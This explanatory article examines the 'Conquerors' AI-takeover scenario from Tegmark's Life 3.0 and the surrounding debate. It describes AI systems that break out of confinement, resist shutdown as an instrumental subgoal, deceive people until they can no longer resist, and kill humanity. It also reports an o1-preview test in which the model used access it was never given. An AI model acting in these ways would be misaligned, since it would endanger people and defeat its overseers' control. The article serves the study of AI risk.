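# The "Conquerors" scenario in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

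## The twelve futures in the book and the place of Conquerors among them

Conquerors is an imagined future in which one or more artificial intelligences (AIs) take control of the world and kill all humans. Nobody manages to stop them, and people probably do not understand the method until it is too late.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) presents Conquerors as one of twelve futures that could follow the race to build machines as capable as people. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster. The founders started FLI in spring 2014, and their first major goal was to make AI safety a mainstream research subject. In January 2015 they brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter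 calling for AI that benefits people. More than eight thousand people signed it. Tegmark left the conference convinced that everyone should be part of the discussion, not just researchers, and he wrote the book to bring them in. He uses "Life 3.0" to mean life that can design both its body and its mind, as a machine might. Humans can design only their minds, by learning, and bacteria can design neither.

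### Basic terms

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whatever they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that results when AI repeatedly improves its own design, which could take a machine from AGI to superintelligence.

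The British mathematician Irving J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Tegmark compares the growth of machine intelligence to a nuclear explosion. Suppose a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its present level, so that dI/dt = kI for a constant k. Its doubling time is then (ln 2)/k. A doubling time of hours or days would produce a fast takeoff. This requires that the machine can get much better through new software alone, since new hardware might take months or years. An AGI that needs $1 million to produce an hour of human-level work will not set off an explosion, because human programmers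 can improve it more cheaply. Once the price falls far below a programmer's wage, its owners can replace the programmers with computing time, which cuts costs further, and the explosion begins. The proportional growth is an assumption. Tegmark reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments that progress past the human level could become either harder or easier, and he leaves both possibilities open.

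The speed of takeoff matters for Conquerors because a fast takeoff could put one AI too far ahead for any rival to catch up. A slow takeoff would more likely leave many competing powers. Tegmark thinks nobody yet knows which to expect. He is just as noncommittal about when AGI will arrive. About half of the AI experts at the Puerto Rico conference guessed it would arrive by 2055, and at a follow-up meeting two years later, about half guessed by 2047.

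### Twelve futures, without odds

The scenarios fill chapter 5, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", where Tegmark asks which future people want. He considers it a mistake to ask only what will happen. That would be the right question if a far more advanced alien civilization were on its way to Earth, since humans would probably have no influence over the outcome. But humans can influence AI because they build it. In the Conquerors scenario, they can do so only before the AI takes over.

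Tegmark opens the chapter with seven questions to the reader. Do you want superintelligence to exist? Should humans still exist, or should machines replace them, merge with them or run their minds as software? Should humans or machines be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should a civilization maximize good experiences, minimize suffering, or leave this to develop on its own? Should life spread into space? Must future beings have a purpose you sympathize with, or is it enough that they seem content, even if their goals look banal? Readers could answer much the same questions online in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*.

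Conquerors settles only the first three: superintelligence exists, humans do not, and machines are in control. The AIs might or might not be conscious, and their goals could be admirable or silly, so people can still disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

Tegmark does not assign Conquerors a probability. He says his list of scenarios is not exhaustive and was chosen to span the range of possibilities, so being one of twelve does not give Conquerors a one-in-twelve chance. The only risk he quantifies in the chapter is accidental nuclear war. He thinks its annual chance is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand, and even at that rate, the probability of a war within 10,000 years would be about 99.995%.

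Tegmark calls the twelve futures "AI aftermath scenarios", and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Ariel Conn, 2017) reprints his short descriptions of them on FLI's website. The table below groups them as he does at the end of the chapter, by what happens to superintelligence and to humanity. Cyborgs are human-machine hybrids, and uploads are human minds transferred into software.

| Outcome | Scenario | In brief |
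|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence coexists with humans because they force it to | Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligent AI and use its inventions, for good or ill |
| Superintelligence coexists with humans because it wants to | Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs live in peace under property rights |
| | Benevolent Dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
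| | Protector God | A hidden AI makes people happier while they still feel in charge |
| | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| An AI prevents superintelligence | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise stays out of the way |
| Humans prevent it | 1984 | A worldwide surveillance state bans certain AI research |
| People forget the technology | Reversion | Humanity goes back to a simple farming life |
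| People lack the incentive to build it | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads share abundance, with a guaranteed income and no property |
| Humanity dies out and AIs replace it | Conquerors | AIs take control and kill everyone |
| | Descendants | AIs replace humans gradually and kindly, and people see them as worthy heirs |
| Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it | Self-Destruction | War, engineered disease or another disaster comes before superintelligence |

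Tegmark's sorting of the scenarios is loose in places. He files Zookeeper under "friendly AI", which he defines elsewhere as superintelligence whose goals align with ours, yet the humans in that scenario lament their fate. The AI keeps a breeding population for roughly the reason people keep pandas, as an entertaining curiosity, and it can do so because the zoo takes almost none of its resources. The balance of power is very close to that in Conquerors, since humans survive only because the AI finds them mildly interesting.

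### How other scenarios could turn into Conquerors

Tegmark introduces Conquerors without explaining how the world got there. But he says several of the other futures may not last, and at least three of them could end in Conquerors. He usually describes the instability and leaves the reader to infer the killing.

In Libertarian Utopia, many superintelligent AIs own most of the world's wealth and agree to protect private property, including that of humans. Tegmark asks why the balance of power among them should last for millennia, when they might merge or the smartest might take over. He also asks why they should respect human property or keep humans around, given that they can do all human work better and more cheaply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replies that this attributes a human emotion to machines, and that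 even humans aren't grateful enough to their own "creator", their DNA, to give up birth control. His reply removes one reason to expect mercy without giving a reason to expect an attack. He describes a slower decline in which AIs persuade people to sell their land, birthrates fall, and humans could die out in a few millennia without anyone killing them. Conquerors also requires an AI that chooses to eliminate humans sooner.

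The most direct route to Conquerors is from Enslaved God, where people confine a superintelligent AI and put it to work. Tegmark believes some researchers aim for this by default when they study how to control or "box" AI. The danger is breakout, in which the AI escapes human control, and he thinks this may happen simply because it is hard to prevent. The story that opens the book shows how much effort prevention could take. A secret group called the Omega Team builds an AI named Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. When the group runs software that Prometheus wrote to transcribe audio, it lets one sound file into a sealed virtual computer and one text file out, then erases the memory. Tighter confinement also leaves the owners less able to use what the AI invents. The Omega Team gives up the lucrative market for computer games altogether, because games need full access to the customer's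 machine.

Competition makes confinement even harder. Tegmark writes that if rival groups each own a confined superintelligence, the group that believes its own is stronger may strike first. The weaker side then has a reason to cut corners and put victory ahead of keeping its AI confined. He ends the sequence with a breakout that leads to "one of our earlier scenarios of free superintelligence". Conquerors comes later in the chapter, so strictly speaking the phrase does not refer to it.

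A few pages later he does make the connection, while discussing whether it would be wrong to enslave an AI that can suffer. One remedy is to build only AIs with no consciousness. He calls this a risky gamble, because if such an AI "breaks out and eliminates humanity", there might be no one left in the universe to experience anything. Another is to let the AI enjoy a virtual world inside its prison, but that could give it a motive to escape, since it could use outside computing power to enrich that world.

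Egalitarian Utopia starts furthest from Conquerors because it has no superintelligence. Tegmark takes it from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, in which robots make everything for free and neural implants connect people to a shared network. His closing summary says that people there lack the incentive to build superintelligence, but his discussion of the scenario calls its absence unexplained and says that "relentless technological progress" may eventually produce it. The network itself might become superintelligent. Or people who already live almost entirely in virtual reality might upload their minds, which could then grow beyond a brain's limits until one began an intelligence explosion. Tegmark doesn't describe the goals of the resulting superintelligence, so it could as easily be a benevolent dictator as a conqueror.

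### Which scenarios would prevent it, and at what cost

Tegmark offers the Gatekeeper scenario as a remedy for this kind of drift. Its AI has the single goal of preventing another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would begin by spreading ideas about the virtues of human self-determination. If researchers pressed on, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. The drawback is that technology would stop advancing for good, and humanity might never leave the Solar System if the journey required superintelligence. The Gatekeeper would also let people cause great suffering or even drive themselves extinct.

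The Benevolent Dictator scenario also prevents a conqueror, because its AI bans any attempt to build a rival, but people lose the freedom to shape their own society. A protector god could presumably block rivals in secret. It would have to allow some preventable suffering to stay hidden, and people would have much cruder technology than it could give them.

All three depend on someone building a superintelligence with the right goal and making sure it keeps that goal as it redesigns itself. Tegmark assumes this for the Gatekeeper. If the builders got it wrong, they would have created what they wanted to prevent.

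In Tegmark's telling, reversion doesn't avoid the problem, because the plan works only if a superintelligence cooperates in its own destruction. The Omegas first use Prometheus to take over the world. An engineered pandemic then cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science, and robots controlled by Prometheus raze the cities. Finally, a nuclear explosion destroys the last robots and Prometheus itself. The plan gives humanity somewhat more than a thousand years, during which an asteroid could wipe it out because it would have no means of defense.

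In the two remaining scenarios, nobody ever builds a superintelligence. In 1984, humanity lives for millennia under a surveillance state that nobody can change, without the benefits that superintelligence could bring. In Self-Destruction, humanity dies out from a cause other than superintelligence.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Dan Falk's review in Undark, *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, found it more grounded than Tegmark's previous book, on multiple universes, and noted that both *Science* and *Nature* had reviewed it favorably. Kirkus Reviews called it an "expert but often wildly speculative rumination". In *When Machines Run Amok* (The Wall Street Journal, 2017), Frank Rose partly credited Tegmark for the growing acceptance of the idea that superintelligence could escape control.

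The astrophysicist Brian Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found the case for caution persuasive but complained that the book had too many plugs for funding FLI. The complaint is fair to keep in mind because Tegmark co-founded the institute, but it does not bear on whether his arguments are sound. Falk did not mention Conquerors by name. He singled out the disaster of Bostrom's machine that kills people to turn their atoms into paper clips, which is also Tegmark's main example of a conqueror with a pointless goal.

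## Why an AI would kill everyone, and how

Tegmark offers several reasons why an AI might exterminate humanity, without choosing among them. The AI might see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, or its reasons might be too complicated for people to understand. He then describes an AI that kills people despite having nothing against them.

In chapter 7, Tegmark uses "goal" to mean whatever outcome a thing's behavior seems to aim at. A machine can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. A heat-seeking missile has one, whether or not it is conscious.

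### Threat, nuisance or waste of resources

People could threaten an AI by accident. Governments keep thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert, and Tegmark points to a long series of mishaps that could set them off. An AI with no hostility toward humanity might still want to remove that danger. It might also decide not to take chances because so many people might be willing to fight a takeover.

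But an AI able to kill everyone easily would have little to fear from people. It could presumably disable their bombs and leave them alive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, gives a stronger version of the motive in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards per person would use less than a trillionth of such an AI's resources.

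An AI might also object to how people treat the planet. Tegmark's example is the current wave of extinctions, which the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert calls the sixth extinction. This motive requires the most assumptions about the AI. The AI would have to value other species, but value humans so little that it would rather kill them than stop the damage some other way.

The resource motive assumes much less. People take up land, use energy and are made of atoms, and an AI could find other uses for all three without disliking anyone.

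Tegmark suggests that an AI might also have reasons beyond human understanding. He compares people to elephants, which could hardly have guessed that humans would kill them to carve their tusks into status symbols, especially when plastic works better and costs less. The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that an AI has no motive just because nobody can think of one. But an AI could equally have reasons nobody can think of for sparing people, so the point doesn't make extermination any more likely.

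### Paper clips and losing chess

Bostrom's paper-clip maximizer, which he introduced in 2003, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It kills purely for resources, turning as many of the Earth's atoms as it can into paper clips and quickly expanding its factories into space.

Bostrom chose a silly goal to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goal. If the thesis is right, a machine could be clever enough to conquer the Earth and still care about paper clips. Tegmark defends this idea with the example of losing chess, a variant in which each player tries to lose. Computers compete at it in tournaments, and they are about as smart as the ones that play to win. He writes that trying to lose may look stupid to people, but only because evolution gave them goals such as victory and survival,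 which an AI may not have.

Unlike a chess program, a superintelligence might reflect on its goals. Tegmark thinks it could come to see its original goal as misguided or even meaningless as it learned more. For example, a machine programmed to get as many human souls as possible into heaven might conclude that there are no souls. Similarly, if ants built a robot to improve their anthills and it became as intelligent as a person, it might well lose interest in anthills. A paper-clip maximizer could lose interest in paper clips in the same way, but so could an initially friendly AI lose interest in people.

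The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a harmful goal is.

### How a harmless goal could lead to conquest

Hardly anyone would ask a superintelligence to make paper clips without limit, so Tegmark also has to explain why AIs with more ordinary goals might turn against people. He does this in chapter 7, not chapter 5. The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any final goal leads to the same few instrumental subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, and Bostrom later developed the argument. Tegmark compares these subgoals to hunger. Evolution favors organisms that leave offspring, and animals seek food because they can't reproduce if they starve.

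His main example is a robot whose only goal is to bring as many sheep as possible from a pasture to a barn before a wolf eats them. Nobody has told it to protect itself, but it has a reason to avoid a nearby bomb, because it can't save any more sheep if it blows up. It also has a reason to explore, because finding a shorter path to the pasture would give the wolf less time to eat. If it explores thoroughly, it will find a potion that makes it run faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf, and it will have a reason to collect both. The goal of saving sheep has led to self-preservation, curiosity and resource-gathering.

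Tegmark applies the same reasoning to goals that sound safe. A superintelligence whose only goal was to minimize harm to humanity would resist shutdown, because it would expect people to harm one another more in its absence. One whose only goal was to play the board game Go as well as possible would rebuild the Solar System as a giant computer, regardless of who lived there. An exception is an AI whose only goal was to destroy itself, which would not resist shutdown.

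The sheep robot has no reason to shoot anyone but the wolf, and no further use for the gun once the last sheep is in the barn, so the example doesn't explain why an AI would kill everyone, as in Conquerors. Tegmark warns about an open-ended goal with no constraints, where more resources always help and nothing counts against killing the people who hold them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denies that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation. Tegmark raises much the same objection. He asks whether it is anthropomorphic to expect ambition from machines, since people design them and they have not had to compete for survival as animals have. He replies that the sheep robot's caution comes from its goal. LeCun could accept this and still be right that intelligence alone doesn't bring such a drive. They would then disagree about whether engineers can build capable machines whose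 goals don't lead to self-preservation.

Tegmark describes two attempts to build an AI that would let people switch it off. One is to build an AI that tries to satisfy its owner's wishes but is unsure what they are. It should let the owner switch it off, because the owner's decision would show that it had misunderstood those wishes. The other is to build an AI that doesn't care if people shut it down or change its goals, which researchers call corrigibility. People might have little time to get this right. Tegmark thinks an AI could go within days or hours from being too limited to understand human goals to being powerful enough to refuse them.

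Tegmark warns against anthropomorphism but does not always avoid it. His conqueror may "feel threatened" by nuclear weapons and "disapprove" of how people manage the planet. Feeling threatened is easy to restate in terms of subgoals, since a nuclear war could keep the AI from achieving almost any goal, but disapproval is harder to restate unless the AI already has a goal that involves other species.

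### The cost of sparing humans

Tegmark's own Zookeeper scenario shows a weakness in the resource motive, because in it the AI needs almost no resources to keep humans alive. If that is right, killing them would free up almost none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replies that an AI would still need a reason to spare the Earth, even if it lost little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its light. The Earth intercepts a fraction πr²/4πd² of that light, where r is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. This is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than a billionth, and the AI would lose that share of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, an amount he would hardly miss but does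 not give to everyone who would like it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. The economic law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Horses, for example, could still work after cars arrived, but feeding them was not always profitable.

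Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, an AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care nothing about the civilization that built it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

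Soares answered that his essay was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as fully aligning its goals with theirs. An AI that cared about something like people might also replace them with a version it preferred. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so using few of its resources. The dispute is therefore mostly about what an AI would come to care about, which can't be settled by calculating the resources humanity would need.

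Christiano also doubted that resources would be the most likely motive. If powerful AIs were at war with one another, one that slowed down to keep the Earth habitable might lose, because a delay of a few days could decide the war even though it would hardly matter in the long run. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people because it had no gentler way to win. Both possibilities make the threat motive more plausible than it is for a single, overwhelmingly powerful AI.

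In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because others, such as aliens, might reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or in an industrial race. After allowing for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

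One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at 10–15% at most. Greenblatt believes that AIs that didn't care at all would kill everyone, so replacing his estimate with this one would make extinction the likely outcome.

### The elephants and the unknown method

Tegmark also uses the elephants to discuss how an AI could kill everyone. He imagines a group of elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether humans could ever wipe them out. Humans were smaller and weaker, and the elephants could not have foreseen that people would destroy their habitats, poison their water and invent guns. He concludes that a large enough gap in intelligence leads to a slaughter rather than a battle. By his count, humans have already driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed most of the animals in the other three.

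Tegmark cites no source for the count. The total depends on which extinct relatives are classed as elephants, and scientists still dispute how far hunting, rather than a changing climate, killed off the mammoths. A larger problem with the comparison is that humans never decided to exterminate elephants. People wanted ivory, meat and land, and the elephants died as a result. Their history is a better model for an AI that kills people as a side effect than for one that sets out to get rid of them. Tegmark adds that the world's governments could quickly and easily kill the remaining elephants if they tried, which supports his claim about ability but not about motive.

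Other animals have fared better alongside humans. The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which are sometimes a nuisance but which humans have no incentive to eradicate, even though they could. However, bees pollinate crops, and an AI that could do all human work better and more cheaply might have no such use for people.

Tegmark's conclusion also depends on how far AI surpasses humans. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because engineers do not face biological limits such as the width of the birth canal. If AI did stay near that level for a while, a takeover might look more like a battle. By Christiano's and Greenblatt's reasoning, that could make killing people more useful to the AI, because they would pose a greater threat to it.

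Nobody can check whether an AI could kill everyone by a method that nobody understands. Tegmark partly answers this objection by inviting readers to play a modern chess engine, since they can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But chess gives both sides equal pieces, and an engine that started with only a king and a pawn against a full set would lose to a competent amateur. A new AI might start with no factories, power stations or robots of its own. Its intelligence would help it acquire them, but the chess analogy doesn't show how fast or how easily.

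### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, studied the methods that people can examine. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, summarizes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team then considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

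Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. According to Vermeer, the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without human support.

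The Conquerors scenario requires everyone to die. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also includes events that kill almost all humans. The difference matters because, according to Vermeer, even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* adds that, for extinction to occur, people would have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

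The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such threats, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that an AI that already controlled the population could kill everyone much more easily, and could take as long as it liked because people would be unlikely to regain control. This answers the worry about scattered survivors well, but the takeover then becomes the difficult part.

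RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction also excludes the paper-clip maximizer, which could kill everyone as a by-product of covering the Earth with factories or blocking its sunlight. That would take far more industrial power than the methods RAND examined, so RAND's findings have little bearing on an AI that already had such power.

### A more confident version of the argument

Tegmark treats Conquerors as one possibility among many, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, expect extinction unless something changes. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods and understanding. The pair usually say the AI would be indifferent to people, who, as Yudkowsky remarked, consist of atoms it "can use for something else". Their argument depends little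 on the AI being offended or frightened, as Tegmark's conqueror is.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone on the claim that developers cannot yet make an AI care about people. If Christiano is right that an AI might care a little anyway, and that this would be enough for it to spare people, that conclusion is much less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that everyone back off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

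### Evidence from current systems

There is some evidence that an AI will look for unexpected ways to reach a goal it has been given. Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that would hand over the text. Yudkowsky expects more of this behavior as companies train models on harder problems, because persistence helps solve them.

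The episode resembles the sheep robot's discovery of the gun, because o1-preview gained access nobody had meant to give it and used that access to finish its task. But the task was itself a break-in, so the testers wanted some resourcefulness. Because the model faced no threat of shutdown, the test also could not show whether it would try to preserve itself.

Today's AI systems are far less capable than Tegmark's conqueror. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have nonetheless recently acted maliciously on their own, much like the rogue agents people fear.

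## How bad it would be, and whether a kinder replacement is better

If Conquerors happened today, about eight billion people would die. Tegmark asks how bad it would be to kill 90% of humans, and how much worse to kill all of them. He thinks the tempting answer to the second question, "10% worse", is clearly too low, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living.

### Killing 90% or 100%

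If we count only people alive today, killing 90% of eight billion people means 7.2 billion deaths. Extinction adds another 800 million, which makes it about 11% worse by this measure.

Now suppose that the survivors rebuild, that the population returns to eight billion, and that people live for 80 years on average. About 100 million people would be born each year. Over a billion years, roughly how long the Earth should stay habitable, that comes to 10¹⁷ births, and extinction would prevent all of them. Killing 90% of people would prevent at most 90 billion births, even if the recovery took a thousand years. Extinction would therefore prevent about a million times as many.

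The result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year from other causes, humanity could expect only about another thousand years and 100 billion births. That is still more than twelve times the number of people alive now. Tegmark imagines a much larger future, with descendants on billions of trillions of planets. He adds that extinction might seem somewhat less horrible to religious people who expect to go to heaven anyway and place little emphasis on the distant future.

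The philosopher Derek Parfit made nearly the same comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion years.

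He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about that sum and more about science, art and progress toward a just world, would mourn the loss of future achievements.

Parfit's argument applies to Conquerors only in part. After a nuclear war that killed 99% of people, the survivors could rebuild. If an AI killed 90% and stayed in control, the rest might spend the next billion years in something like the Zookeeper scenario, so sparing them would preserve much less of the future. An AI that killed everyone might go on to do science or enjoy its existence, in which case both of Parfit's groups would have to ask how much of what they value had been lost.

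### People who are never born

Some people reject the argument because they deny that failing to create people harms anyone. On this view, harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who never exists is not worse off, so the 10¹⁷ missing people are not victims. Extinction is still worse than killing 90% of humanity, but mainly because it kills 800 million more people and ends whatever the survivors hoped to pass on.

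Someone who holds this view can still care about the future. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills thousands. The technician's choice can harm these people, even though they aren't alive when he makes it, because they will be alive when the tank leaks. Extinction is different because nobody is alive afterward to be harmed.

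In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that morality can't depend only on effects on particular people. A risky energy policy would change how people live and whom they have children with, so after a few centuries different people would be alive than if the policy had not been adopted. If an accident killed some of them, the policy would not have made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The policy would be worse for no one, yet Parfit thinks there must be a moral objection to it.

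Derek Parfit concluded that the right principle must account for both the quality and the quantity of lives, but admitted that he had not found it. One obstacle was what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The figure of 10¹⁷ is open to the same problem, since it measures the number of lives but not how good they would be.

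Parfit's example shows that one future can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. But both futures in the example contain people, so someone could agree that future people should have good lives and still see no reason to make sure there are any.

People can condemn Conquerors without settling this question, because AI kills eight billion people in that scenario whichever view is right. The question matters much more for Descendants, where humanity dies out without the AIs killing anyone.

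### Does humanity deserve to be replaced?

Most people Tegmark knows cringe at the thought of human extinction. A few are so angry at how humans treat one another and other living things that they hope something more intelligent and deserving will take over. He illustrates this view with Agent Smith, an AI in the film *The Matrix*, who says that humans, like a virus, multiply until they have used up every natural resource and then spread elsewhere.

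Tegmark replies that a civilization isn't ethically better just because it is more powerful, and that many people now associate "might makes right" with fascism. This doesn't quite answer Agent Smith, who complains about how humans behave, not how weak they are. Tegmark's other point, that whatever replaced humans might not be better, answers him more directly. The paper-clip maximizer would use up resources far more thoroughly than people do, and would destroy other species as well as humans.

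### Death by banality

Conquerors might build a civilization with goals that people would find sophisticated and worthy, or their goals might be "pathetically banal", such as making paper clips. Tegmark adapts another example of a banal goal from roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*.

In the story, an alien civilization sends people a computer program by radio. When they run the program, it turns out to be an AI that improves itself and takes over the world. Nobody knows what its goal is. It covers the rocky planets and asteroids with factories, power plants and supercomputers, then surrounds the Sun with a structure that captures all its energy. As humanity dies out, the last people take some comfort in thinking the AI must be doing something magnificent.

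All of that energy goes into radio antennas the size of the Solar System, which rebroadcast the original message. Someone created the message billions of years ago as a sick joke, and their entire civilization has long been extinct. The program in the message still spreads at the speed of light and destroys any young civilization curious enough to run it.

A paper-clip factory looks pointless, but in the "Conquerors" scenario the AI's engineering is so impressive that the victims mistake it for a sign of a worthy purpose. Advanced technology shows only that an AI is good at reaching its goal. People would have to know what that goal is before they could take any comfort in being replaced.

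But a civilization with a banal goal could still have some value. Evolution favors creatures that copy their genes, which is hardly nobler than copying a radio message, yet it produced people who enjoy music. Whether the AI's supercomputers experience anything might matter as much as what the antennas are for.

### A universe without experience

Tegmark cares a great deal about whether the AI that replaces humanity is conscious. If the unconscious AI from his discussion of the Enslaved God scenario escaped and eliminated humanity, he writes, it would arguably be "the worst scenario imaginable". He thinks galaxies are beautiful only because someone sees them. If unconscious machines settled the cosmos, he argues, it would all be "a huge and meaningless waste of space", however fancy their architecture.

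In chapter 1, Tegmark calls machine consciousness irrelevant to the risk from AI, because it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the driverless car that hits them feels anything. Consciousness doesn't affect whether an AI can kill everyone, but it may affect how much of value is left afterward.

An unconscious universe might not be the worst outcome. Tegmark points out elsewhere in the chapter that someone in Libertarian Utopia could torture an uploaded copy of an enemy, causing far more pain than a biological body can feel. An unconscious universe seems better than one full of such suffering.

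Tegmark's judgment of what follows the killing depends on what the AIs want, whether they have experiences, and whether those experiences are good. He would regret the outcome much less if the AIs were conscious and had admirable goals than if they were unconscious and rebroadcast a joke, but neither their consciousness nor their goals would excuse the killing.

### The Descendants scenario

Humanity also dies out in the Descendants scenario, but in a way that Tegmark thinks some people may feel better about. He takes the idea from Moravec, who wrote that AIs would one day seek their own fortunes, like natural children, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

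The AIs offer every human an adorable robotic child with superb social skills. It learns from its parents, adopts their values, and makes them feel proud and loved. A global one-child policy gradually shrinks the human population, and the AIs treat the remaining humans so well that they consider themselves the luckiest generation ever. Tegmark notes that everyone already expects to die and leave the world to others, so the only change is that the others are different and arguably more capable and noble.

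If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Starting from eight billion people, it would take about 33 generations, or 800 to 1,000 years, to reach the last human, and roughly eight billion more people would be born along the way. Tegmark thinks the one-child policy might not be necessary, because birthrates could fall far enough by themselves, as in Libertarian Utopia. They would fall faster if entertainment became so good that hardly anyone bothered to have children.

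Tegmark expects some people to object that AIs without consciousness or souls can't count as descendants. Family life could also be awkward. Parents today with a baby and a puppy find both cute at first, but they soon take the puppy less seriously and keep it on a leash. Parents raising a robot baby and a human baby might end up treating the human child like the puppy.

### How different are the two scenarios?

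Tegmark claims that over the next few billion years, the Conquerors and Descendants scenarios differ only in how the last humans are treated, including how happy they are and what they believe will happen after they die.

This is true only if the successors do the same things in both scenarios. Robotic children who had really adopted their parents' values might build the society their parents dreamed of, while a conqueror might build antennas. The difference could last for billions of years and would matter enormously by Tegmark's own standards.

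Tegmark doubts that parents could tell whether the robot children were sincere. The children might be playing along, waiting until the last humans had died happy before making paper clips. Human affections are easy to manipulate, so an AI with almost any goal could persuade people that it shared their values. Even honest robots would be pretending to some extent, since they would have to slow down drastically to hold a conversation. Once the last humans had died, nobody would be left to enforce any promise the robots had made.

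An AI that could easily kill everyone would have little reason to fake kindness for a thousand years. Deception makes more sense early on, while people could still stop the AI. Centuries of kindness after that would be some evidence that the AI cared about people, but weaker evidence about its other plans, because treating a shrinking population well would take very little of its resources.

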